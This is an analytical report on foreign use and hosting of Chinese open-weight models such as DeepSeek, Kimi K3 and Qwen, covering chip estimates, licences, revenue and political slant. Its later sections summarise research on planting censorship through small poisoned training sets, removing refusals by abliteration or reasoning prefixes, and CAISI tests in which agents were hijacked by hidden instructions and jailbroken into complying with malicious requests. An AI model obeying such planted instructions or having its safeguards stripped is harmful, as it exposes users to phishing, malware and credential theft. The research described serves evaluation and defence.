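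DoorDash, the food delivery company, has not paid a Chinese developer either. It has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each took at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. It told the committees that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

The third company is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, by further training a Moonshot model. Customers bought Composer 2 as an Anysphere product, and the public learned of its origin only when an independent developer worked it out. A count of Chinese model use based on product names would miss Composer 2.

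None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment from Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees describe them as illustrations, and because Congress picked them out, they don't show how common such use is. Other measures miss use like theirs. Surveys of company spending on AI suppliers will usually leave it out because the developer sends no invoice, and router data leaves it out because the requests don't pass through a router. DoorDash's use of 25 model families became known because a congressional committee asked.

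Airbnb's use of Qwen would also look small if measured in tokens. Even if each of its 330,000 daily tasks took 10,000 tokens, a week's work would come to 23 billion tokens, about one five-thousandth of what the top Chinese models handled on OpenRouter. But Airbnb is a large company that relies on Qwen to deal with its customers, which probably matters more for dependence than an agent repeatedly rereading the same files.

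### Who served the tokens

Whether the decoupling claim holds in practice depends on how much foreign use goes through foreign hosts. No public figures seem to show how worldwide use of DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen models is split between the developers' own services and other hosts, though OpenRouter publishes the split for some models on its own platform.

On 23 November OpenRouter listed 29 hosts for the older V4.1 Flash. They included Google, CoreWeave, Together and Fireworks, as well as Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and SiliconFlow. DeepSeek was not listed because it had moved its own service to the October version.

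By 1 December there were 25 hosts, and OpenRouter reports each one's share of the tokens. Going by the prices they charged, six non-Chinese companies (Wafer, DeepInfra, Inference.net, CoreWeave, Cohere and DigitalOcean) served about 60% between them. Chinese hosts, Google, Together, Fireworks and others served the rest.

Traffic for an older DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, was more concentrated. One host served 38.5% of it in mid-November, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423*. The host's price structure suggests it was DeepInfra.

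So foreign hosts clearly dominate for the older V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek itself has stopped serving. That makes it a slightly odd test, and it had only 15.4 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, compared with 65 trillion for the October version. OpenRouter describes the October version as served by DeepSeek, but Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick counted at least 16 other companies serving it outside China. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that the same command starts either version, so a host can switch easily. At least one of these hosts was probably selling the October version through OpenRouter, because the lowest price shown there, $0.006 per million input tokens, is the same unusual price that Relace, one such company, charged for the older version. It is unknown how much of the 65 trillion tokens each company served.

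Foreign hosts could have served anywhere from 8% to nearly 100% of the 111 trillion tokens that week for the top Chinese models, a range too wide to settle the argument. Six non-Chinese companies served about 60% of the older version's 15.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 9 trillion, which sets the lower limit. If DeepSeek served every token of the October version, all other hosts and developers together served at most 46 trillion, or 42% of the week's total. If DeepSeek served little of it, foreign hosts may have served nearly everything.

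*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, before the update. Its use fell to 15.4 trillion after DeepSeek moved to the better version, which would make sense if DeepSeek had been serving most of those tokens. But the drop is weak evidence of that, because customers of other hosts had the same reasons to switch.

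In 2025 use shifted towards foreign hosts. About four months after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, SemiAnalysis found that use of R1 and DeepSeek's V3 model on third-party hosts had grown nearly twentyfold. Visits to DeepSeek's own website fell over the same period. SemiAnalysis's figures for the hosts also came from OpenRouter, and it cautioned that use inside China is poorly tracked.

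Even a complete list of hosts would leave some doubt about whose chips they use. Airbnb is a clearer case than anything on OpenRouter because Airbnb's own suppliers run the servers, which are in the United States.

### How many chips this takes

The number of chips needed to serve a given amount of traffic is roughly

chips = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation)

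For each token, the chip does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice.

The 111 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November average 184 million per second. A model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 7.4 quintillion operations per second to process them. An H100 can do about 990 trillion at its peak, or about 297 trillion at 30% utilisation, so the traffic would need about 24,800 H100s running day and night.

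The estimate falls to 14,700 chips with the real parameter counts for V4.1 Flash, whose two versions handled 72% of the Chinese traffic in question. The model is unusual in using 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to OpenRouter. The lower estimate uses nine input tokens for every output token, following Artificial Analysis's assumption that out of every ten tokens, seven are repeated input, two are new input and one is output. It still assumes 20 billion active parameters for the other models.

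Repeated input reduces the number of chips needed much further, because a host with a cache only has to store and fetch its earlier results. If repeated input took no computation, 4,900 chips would be enough.

Output raises the estimate again, because the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for every token it writes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At one byte per parameter, it could read V4.1 Flash's 16 billion output parameters, and so write a token, about 200 times a second for a single user. This would use less than 1% of the chip's processing power. (The whole model is much too large for one H100, but the arithmetic is similar when many chips share the work.) Hosts can use more of the processing power by serving many users at once, so that each parameter read from memory is used for several replies. This works less well for mixture-of-experts models,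 because different users' tokens need different experts.

With Somala's figure of 10% utilisation for output, and 30% for input, the total is 9,200 chips. At 3% for output, it is almost back where it started:

| Assumptions, each row building on the last | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 20 billion active parameters, 30% utilisation | 24,800 |
| DeepSeek's actual parameter counts | 14,700 |
| Repeated input takes no computation | 4,900 |
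| Output at 10% utilisation | 9,200 |
| Output at 3% utilisation | 24,000 |

If 90% of input is repeated, as OpenRouter's hosts recorded for V4.1 Flash, the estimate of 9,200 chips falls to about 7,600. Hosts also need spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns, which might double any of these estimates.

A test on real hardware leads to a somewhat higher estimate. The cloud company Vultr measured the older V4 Flash on a server with what appear to be eight B200 chips, and its chart shows speeds of up to 57,000 tokens per second, counting input and output together. At that speed, processing the 30% of tokens that were not repeated input would take about 7,700 B200s, which have the processing power of about 18,000 H100s.

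Prices also limit the number of chips, because hosts can't spend more on hardware than they take in for long. In early December, customers paid an average of about 2.4 cents per million input tokens and 76 cents per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash. If one token in ten is output, 15.4 trillion tokens bring in about $1.5 million. Hyperstack rents H100s for about $2 an hour, so $1.5 million pays for about 4,450 of them for a week. The formula, with output at 10% utilisation, gives 1,100 for the same traffic. If all 111 trillion tokens earned as much per token, the limit would be about 32,000 H100s. The actual number could be higher, because some hosts were offering discounts of up to 50% and may have been losing money.

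All these estimates are small by the standards of the chip trade. Even 32,000 H100s is less than 4% of the 879,000 chips that Washington approved for sale to China. By the same formula, DeepSeek could have served all 65 trillion tokens of its October version that week with about 4,600 H100s, so foreign hosts would have saved it few chips by taking over part of the work. Even with a chip shortage, China could handle by itself the traffic that is most widely quoted as evidence that Chinese AI is coming to dominate the world market.

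That is partly because V4.1 Flash needs so little compute per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion active parameters, so the same 65 trillion tokens would take about 38,000 H100s, eight times as many as V4.1 Flash. Moonshot could therefore run out of capacity at a volume of tokens that DeepSeek could easily serve, and foreign hosts help a developer much more with a model like K3. If customers abroad move from cheap, small models to large ones, the number of chips needed will grow much faster than one would expect from the rankings.

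The biggest uncertainty, which the formula doesn't include, is what fraction of the world's use of Chinese models goes through OpenRouter. If it were one token in fifty, and the rest used similar models in a similar way, total use would take about 460,000 H100s, and it would matter a great deal who owned them. Much of that use would be inside China, where foreign hosts are little help. Airbnb's customer support would need only about 15 H100s, assuming 10,000 tokens per task, 20 billion active parameters and 10% utilisation. Thousands of companies could run similar customer support without using a noticeable share of the world's chips.

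## Why Chinese developers let others serve their models, and what they earn

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell the model in competition with it. This is odd, given how expensive the models are to develop. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million.

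The chip controls are one possible explanation for why Chinese developers let others serve their models. A company without enough chips to serve all its customers loses little when someone else serves the rest. If this is the main reason, the controls have helped create the foreign hosting that now weakens them, and Chinese companies with plenty of chips would be less likely to let others serve their models.

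### Chip shortages as a motive

Chinese labs talk about their limited computing power "all the time", Chan told Scientific American, and publishing a strong model spreads it to users the developer lacks the hardware to serve. Moonshot, for example, was short of capacity months before it stopped taking new subscriptions for K3. Soon after it released the earlier K2.5 model, it had few tokens per minute left to offer new customers, and some businesses promised or prepaid tens of millions of dollars for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

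Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth, though they accept that the controls make it hard for Chinese companies to serve a mass market. They borrow a distinction that Amit Kumar drew in the Indian newspaper The Hindu between training, which needs a stock of computing power, and serving, which needs a flow. A training run needs a fixed amount of computation, so a company with half as many chips can take roughly twice as long. It can gather the chips over several years and from several sources, and it keeps the weights afterwards. Serving continues for as long as the company has customers, and they won't wait hours for chips to become free. If twice as many people send requests, the company needs about twice as many chips that day. Kotasthane and colleagues write that a mass-market AI service routinely takes ten to a hundred times as many chips to run as to train.

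They agree with the supporters of chip controls up to this point, but disagree that the shortage leads companies to publish their models. First, they think Chinese cloud companies have spare inference capacity.

The paper's evidence of spare capacity is weak. The only source cited in that passage is a June 2025 report that Chan himself helped write, and weekly traffic on OpenRouter alone has grown thirtyfold since late 2025. The paper also cites pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise prices, which more often indicates too little capacity than too much. Idle chips in one company's data centre don't help another company unless it can rent them and they suit its model. Older chips can handle ordinary inference, as the paper says, but K3 is so large that Hyperstack used 32 H100s to run it.

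The second argument, which compares companies, is better. Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese cloud company and also publishes the most models. Meta published its Llama models even though it had one of the world's largest collections of chips and was not constrained by export controls. So a company can have good reasons to publish its models even when it isn't short of chips.

A chip shortage may still matter to the companies that have one. If scarcity were the main motive, according to the paper, companies with few chips would publish their models and companies with many would keep theirs behind a paid service. Alibaba partly fits this pattern. It has tried selling its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, according to the newsletter Interconnected, whereas Moonshot, with far fewer chips, published K3, its best model at the time. Many of the models Alibaba publishes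 are small enough to run on a laptop, and a company doesn't need outside help to serve those.

The halt to K3 subscriptions doesn't settle the question either. Moonshot made its promise to publish the weights at K3's launch, before it ran out of capacity, so the halt can't have caused the release. But after K2.5, the company may well have expected a shortage.

A halt also doesn't prove that export controls are to blame. OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions in September 2026 because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to a news item listed beside DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026), and no export controls limit what OpenAI can buy. DeepSeek froze registrations in January 2025 when its app suddenly became the most downloaded in the United States, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute to poor planning. How long the disruption lasts is a better sign of a real shortage, since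 a company that can buy chips freely should recover sooner. Moonshot's service was still slow in late November, four months after the halt, although by then the company may have moved chips to its newer model.

In March 2024, when Kimi was still a closed model, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead". According to Interconnected, the first Kimi model then did so poorly that Moonshot decided to publish its successors. Moonshot's problem at that point was a lack of users, which more chips would not have solved. In August 2025, after publishing K2, Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a strategy. He said it did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that trains K2 further to make a legal agent. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of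 the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese developers in general share their models because "they cannot win on a closed-source basis".

So a lack of chips probably wasn't why Moonshot started publishing its models. But by the time of K3, the shortage had reduced the revenue Moonshot lost by publishing, because a company that is already turning customers away loses few sales when others serve them. The two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Chan says only that limited computing power makes publishing more attractive, and Kotasthane and colleagues allow that it may be a secondary factor.

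Foreign hosts serve K3 to customers whom Moonshot could not have served, and for the chip controls this matters more than why Moonshot published the model. The motive does help predict whether Chinese companies will keep publishing. If they publish mainly to get noticed, they may stop once they are famous, even if they are still short of chips.

### What hosts owe the developer

A permissive licence lets anyone use a model commercially for free. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for K2 was nearly as permissive. According to Willison, it required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Under terms like these, a host keeps everything its customers pay, and companies that use the models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, owe the developer nothing.

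Moonshot AI's licence for K3 keeps the rule about displaying the name. It also requires companies that sell "Model as a Service" to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a model and letting them control its inputs, settings or training data. The limit covers revenue from all sources, so Amazon was far over it before selling any access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects nearly every company that resells models to need an agreement.

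The exceptions are broad. Routers owe nothing for passing requests along, and a company can use K3 internally for free. A company that builds K3 into a finished product, such as a support assistant or a coding tool, doesn't need an agreement, because it isn't selling the model as a service. Airbnb could replace Qwen with K3 and still pay the developer nothing, though at its size it would have to show its users the name "Kimi K3". Microsoft also sells access to models, so it would need an agreement before putting K3 into any product for customers.

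Companies that buy K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners don't have to display the name. Together AI (2026), which announced a partnership with Moonshot two days after the weights came out, advertises this as a benefit. A company could sell a product built on K3 without telling its users where the model came from, as Anysphere did with an earlier Moonshot model.

Moonshot can't see how many tokens a host sells, so it has to give hosts a reason to cooperate. Together AI gets each of Moonshot's open-weight models on launch day, and Moonshot checks that Together AI's version performs properly. Fireworks and Baseten, which share revenue with Moonshot, can also prepare for a release in advance. The host umans.ai could sell K3 without an agreement, probably because it is small.

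Revenue sharing may also affect prices, because a host that owes Moonshot part of every sale has less room to cut its price. Most of the first K3 hosts charged the same as Moonshot, whereas hosts' prices for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash differed by a factor of five. But K3's weights had been out for only hours when Willison compared prices, and few companies had the hardware to run the model, so competition between hosts may not have started yet.

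K3 suits this kind of licence because it is big. Analysts told Reuters that few customers would run it themselves, so most have to go through a host, which Moonshot can find and bill. A similar rule would earn Alibaba almost nothing from people who run a small Qwen model on a laptop.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

By late August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3 on their clouds. *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, cites three people familiar with the talks, who said the discussions were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. In July, the Chinese company Chinasoft International also said it would share revenue with Moonshot, but did not disclose how much.

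Besides the sales split, the companies still had to agree on how to audit token use and on access to data. A percentage of sales is worth little to Moonshot if it can't check the sales. Reuters doesn't say which data was at issue, but if Moonshot could see what customers asked K3 to do, it would regain usage information that developers normally lose when others host their models. That access would be hard for a large cloud company to grant. Together AI, for one, promises its customers that it keeps none of their data.

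Neither Moonshot nor the three cloud companies seem to have announced a deal since then. In September, *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) still described cloud companies as a possible new source of income for Moonshot. But Amazon was selling K3 on Bedrock by late November. If Amazon is following the licence, it must have reached some agreement with Moonshot, perhaps for much less than 30%.

Microsoft's customers could buy K3 within days of its release, before Reuters reported the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Microsoft handles the purchase and billing while Fireworks runs the model. Microsoft's catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. Under this arrangement, any payment to Moonshot presumably comes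 from Fireworks.

Interconnected points out that all of these agreements have a drawback for Moonshot, because a contract with an American company is easier for Washington to prohibit than a download.

### What Moonshot earns from $100 of sales

Suppose customers spend $100 on K3 at Moonshot's prices. If each request has 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, as in the umans.ai tests, it costs about 4 cents, so $100 buys roughly 2,500 requests and about 2.5 million tokens of output. In the engineers' best setup, 16 B300 chips generated 1,163 tokens per second, so the work would take 36 minutes, or 9.7 chip-hours. Hyperstack rents H100s for about $2 an hour, and a B300 has a little more than twice the processing power, so $5 an hour is a reasonable guess at its rent. At that rate, renting the chips would cost about $48.

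| How the customer buys K3 | Moonshot receives | Moonshot keeps after paying for chips | Host keeps after paying for chips | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | $100 | $52 | nothing | chips Moonshot owns or rents |
| Host that pays Moonshot 30% | $30 | $30 | $22 | chips the host owns or rents |
| Host that pays Moonshot nothing | $0 | $0 | $52 | chips the host owns or rents |

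The table leaves out staff costs and the cost of training K3, which is the same in all three cases. It also assumes the chips are always busy. If they stand idle half the time, they cost twice as much per request, and Moonshot keeps only about $3 from its own service. A host that paid 30% would then lose $27. To break even, it would have to keep its chips busy about 69% of the time. This may be one reason the large cloud companies were slow to accept the 30% figure.

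When Moonshot has spare chips, it loses $22 on every customer who goes to a host that pays it 30%, and $52 if the host pays nothing. When Moonshot has no spare chips, it couldn't have made the sale anyway, so a host that pays 30% earns it an extra $30. In practice, only some of a host's customers would otherwise have bought from Moonshot. By these figures, a host that pays 30% leaves Moonshot better off as long as that share is below 58%.

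Revenue sharing thus weakens the link between chips and money in Heim's argument. Moonshot can earn money from customers it lacks the chips to serve, and spend it on its next model. But it earns considerably less per sale than it would if it had enough chips to serve those customers itself, and it earns only from hosts that pay.

### Where the developers' money comes from

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly the current month's regular income multiplied by 12, passed $100 million in early March 2026. It was $300 million in June and more than $1 billion in August, and the company hopes to reach $2 billion by the end of the year, according to the Bloomberg figures that 杨 relays. The largest jump came just after Moonshot published K3 and other companies began to sell it. Competition from these hosts evidently didn't stop Moonshot's own sales from growing, though the company might have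 earned more if it had kept K3 closed.

Most of this money seems to come from Moonshot's own service. Bloomberg's sources credited subscriptions and the models that Moonshot hosts online. Business customers who used Moonshot's programming interface brought in 70% of its revenue in July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). To earn $1 billion a year at the rates in the example, Moonshot would need about 11,000 B300s running constantly. To earn as much from a 30% share of other hosts' sales, it would need them to sell $3.3 billion worth of K3 a year.

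Moonshot has also been the only company serving its latest models for about the first two weeks, because it released the weights later. Waiting longer would bring in more money, and Kotasthane and colleagues think Chinese companies may eventually hold back the weights of their best models for six months.

Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign customers because customers in China pay little for text. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes foreign demand as the growth engine for Chinese labs, which earn an increasing share of their revenue abroad. Foreign hosts therefore compete with developers for the customers most willing to pay, which gives developers a strong reason to charge hosts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee see the new licences as part of a deliberate plan by China to make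 companies dependent on its models and then raise the price. K3's licence is also what one would expect from a company that spent heavily on training, hopes to go public and sees other companies making money from its work.

Alibaba instead uses open models to attract customers to its cloud business, which sells the computing power to train and run AI. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that publishing models will "drive demand for AI" and for that computing power. He thinks companies that only develop models will struggle to earn money from open ones, but those that also own a cloud can charge for the computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who build on free Qwen models, but a large cloud company would probably have grown quickly during an AI boom anyway.

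The plan makes money only when customers rent Alibaba's chips, so Alibaba earns nothing when Airbnb runs Qwen on other companies' servers. Its earnings from Qwen therefore depend on its own computing power as much as they would with a closed model, and chip controls can limit them. Kotasthane and colleagues also think that foreign customers are not yet tied closely enough to Chinese clouds to stay if Alibaba stopped publishing its models. Alibaba may have noticed the weakness, since it reserves its most advanced model for its own cloud and, according to Reuters, has been seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open-weight model.

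DeepSeek has less need to earn money. It has no conventional business model and is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society, and its investors expect the state to support it in the long run. The House committees say that other leading Chinese developers also make heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap computing power help to cover. Kotasthane and colleagues report that local governments in China give out vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cost of renting computing power to train models.

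Moonshot also raised more than $2 billion from private investors in May, several times what it was then earning in a year. Its valuation rose from $18 billion in March to $50 billion in September. Some of that increase surely reflects the fame it gained by publishing its models, so openness may have brought Moonshot more money from investors than it ever will from hosts. The company can use that money to train its next model even if foreign hosts pay it nothing, which further weakens the link between customers and chips in Heim's argument. But investors expect revenue eventually, and however Moonshot gets its money, it can buy only the chips that sellers are allowed to supply.

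### What American companies earn

American companies may gain more than Chinese ones when a Chinese model runs in the United States. If an American host pays Moonshot 30%, the host and the owner of the chips keep $70 of every $100, or all of it if the host pays nothing. Part of that goes to Nvidia, which designed the chips. Nvidia also benefits when Moonshot rents Nvidia chips to serve customers itself. In the example, $48 of the $100 then goes to the owner of the data centre, which may well be outside China.

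The amounts that hosts could pay Chinese developers are also small so far. The top Chinese models handled 111 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. At the average price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a year of usage at that rate would cost customers about $560 million. If foreign hosts had served all of it and paid developers 30%, the developers would have received a combined $170 million or so a year, a sixth of Moonshot's annualized revenue in August. K3 costs far more per token than V4.1 Flash, so this total could rise quickly if customers switched to larger models.

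However, some of the money that American hosts earn would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An investor quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues said that Indian start-ups were cutting their costs by "an order of magnitude" with Chinese models. If an American company switched from $100 a month of Claude to $10 of DeepSeek on an American host, no money would go to China, but American AI companies would earn $90 less in total. Kotasthane and colleagues think this pressure on prices is one reason for publishing the models, since American labs fund their research partly by charging for access. They also admit that the labs can still charge high prices for their best models. Anthropic's large share of spending on OpenRouter supports this.

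Some of the hosts' revenue comes from work that customers would not have paid an American lab to do. DoorDash, for example, may use some of its 25 families of Chinese models for jobs that would not be worth doing at the price of a closed model. Such jobs bring business to the host and Nvidia without taking any from American labs. There are no public figures on how common this is, so it is unknown whether Chinese models have so far increased or reduced the total earnings of American AI companies.

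## What influence China gains from models that others run

China's government hopes to gain influence from open models as well as sales. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's annual AI conference in person for the first time and promised to provide AI as an "international public good", according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization there, with 29 founding members.

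Official documents contain little about how a free model would bring influence, but some Chinese academics are more specific. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". The House committees quote researchers at a state academy who describe China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

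A model could give China influence through its answers, through security weaknesses, through dependence on Chinese developers, or through the chips and cloud services that Chinese companies sell with it. Hosting the model outside China affects each of these differently.

### What the models say about China

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to incite separatism or harm the nation's image. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator makes each provider prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

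A developer can comply with China's content rules by filtering answers on its own service or by training the model to avoid certain topics. Foreign hosts don't get the filter, but they do get the effects of the training because these are in the weights.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1 model, which censored its answers even when people ran it on their own machines. They gathered questions about topics that are sensitive in China, dropped those that American models also flagged as harmful, and kept 10,030 that R1 did not answer properly. R1 seldom refused outright. In 97% of cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to Beijing, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

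They then tried the same questions in other languages and on other DeepSeek models:

| Model | Language | Refusals and stock answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (they chose the questions this way) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 on Microsoft's cloud | English | 13.4% |
| Six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

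The six small models, derived from Qwen and Llama, hardly censor at all, so a derivative does not automatically pick up the censorship of the model it learned from. But adding censorship takes little training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and a small Qwen model trained on them censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores barely changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

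*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a different result for R1. The study put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, to R1 on Amazon Bedrock and to other companies' models. R1's answers stood out from the rest on DeepSeek's service but not on Bedrock. This may be because of how the hosts start the model's reply. Naseh and colleagues found that when they began R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", it reasoned normally and answered 98% of the questions it had censored. A host whose software always opens the reasoning in a similar way might unintentionally remove most of the censorship.

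How often newer models repeat the Communist Party's talking points depends heavily on the language used. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. On an earlier set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If other models resemble Kimi, the slant is strongest in Chinese, which is widely spoken in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and weakest in some of the main languages of the developing countries that Beijing most wants to win over.

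Slant also varies by developer. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to people. Of the four Chinese developers' models it covered, only Alibaba's Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Zhipu's GLM 4 ended up close to neutral, and post-training moved 01.AI's Yi 1.5 slightly against China. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also traces Qwen2.5's sensitivity about Chinese politics to post-training, but does not establish whether Alibaba intended the effect. These results make it hard to generalise about "Chinese models", and a company worried about slant can choose another model.

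False answers are harder to notice than refusals. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt it.

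### How far further training removes the slant

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to train the censorship out. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and published the result as R1-1776. The retrained model did not refuse or give a stock answer to any of the 10,030 questions in *R1dacted*.

However, R1-1776 was not more accurate than the original R1. Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare R1-1776's answers with those of the original, which had been made to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 judged the original more factual 58% of the time, and o3 62.5%. For example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges also make mistakes, but Perplexity seems to have taught the model to answer without making sure it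 knew the answers.

A cheaper method, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove the internal signal that makes a model refuse. Volunteers publish many "uncensored" models made this way. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, compared an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the original, scoring both from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's. Abliteration ended all refusals to answer questions about 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese.

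Placing four sentences of instructions before every conversation worked much better, and the abliterated Qwen then scored between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko obviously has a side in the dispute over Taiwan, and tested heavily compressed versions of the models, which may behave differently from the full ones. Still, the change in the scores doesn't depend on who is right. Anyone who runs a model, or builds a product on it, can add instructions like these for practically nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise concludes that R1's censorship isn't easy to remove but isn't permanent either.

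Few hosts have a reason to change the model's answers, though. Customers who buy access to K3 expect the version Moonshot published, and testing firms give hosts lower scores when their versions differ. So the slant usually reaches the customer. But most of the known foreign use is in coding agents and customer support, such as Airbnb's, where Taiwan seldom comes up. The slant matters more in schools and in products that answer questions about news and history.

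Some of China's influence on AI answers is independent of Chinese models, so chip controls can't affect it. Ko also tested an Nvidia model, which gave the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic a probability of 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China and 0.06 in Taiwan's traditional characters. Nvidia used some data from Chinese models in training, but web text alone may explain the gap. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

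### Security risks that remain in the weights

The most common objection to the developers' own apps is probably that they send users' data to China, which does not happen when a foreign company runs the model.

Weaknesses in the model itself remain even when it is hosted outside China. In 2025, CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

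Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, as a foreign host would. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked. An automated search for new attacks took longer to break GLM-5.2 than to break the other open-weight models in the test, although closed American models resisted it better. Chinese developers can therefore fix this weakness, and a company that runs agents should check the particular model it uses.

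GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less impressive. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, which gave them some advantage in the comparison. A host could put similar filters in front of GLM-5.2, but someone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards, which the House committees say takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

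These risks are serious, but it is hard to see how they give Beijing influence. A criminal in any country can hijack a badly protected agent or use an unguarded model to write malware. China would gain a special advantage only if a model contained a weakness that China alone knew about. Buyers can't rule this out, because the developers don't publish their training data and nobody can read a model's hidden behaviour directly from the weights.

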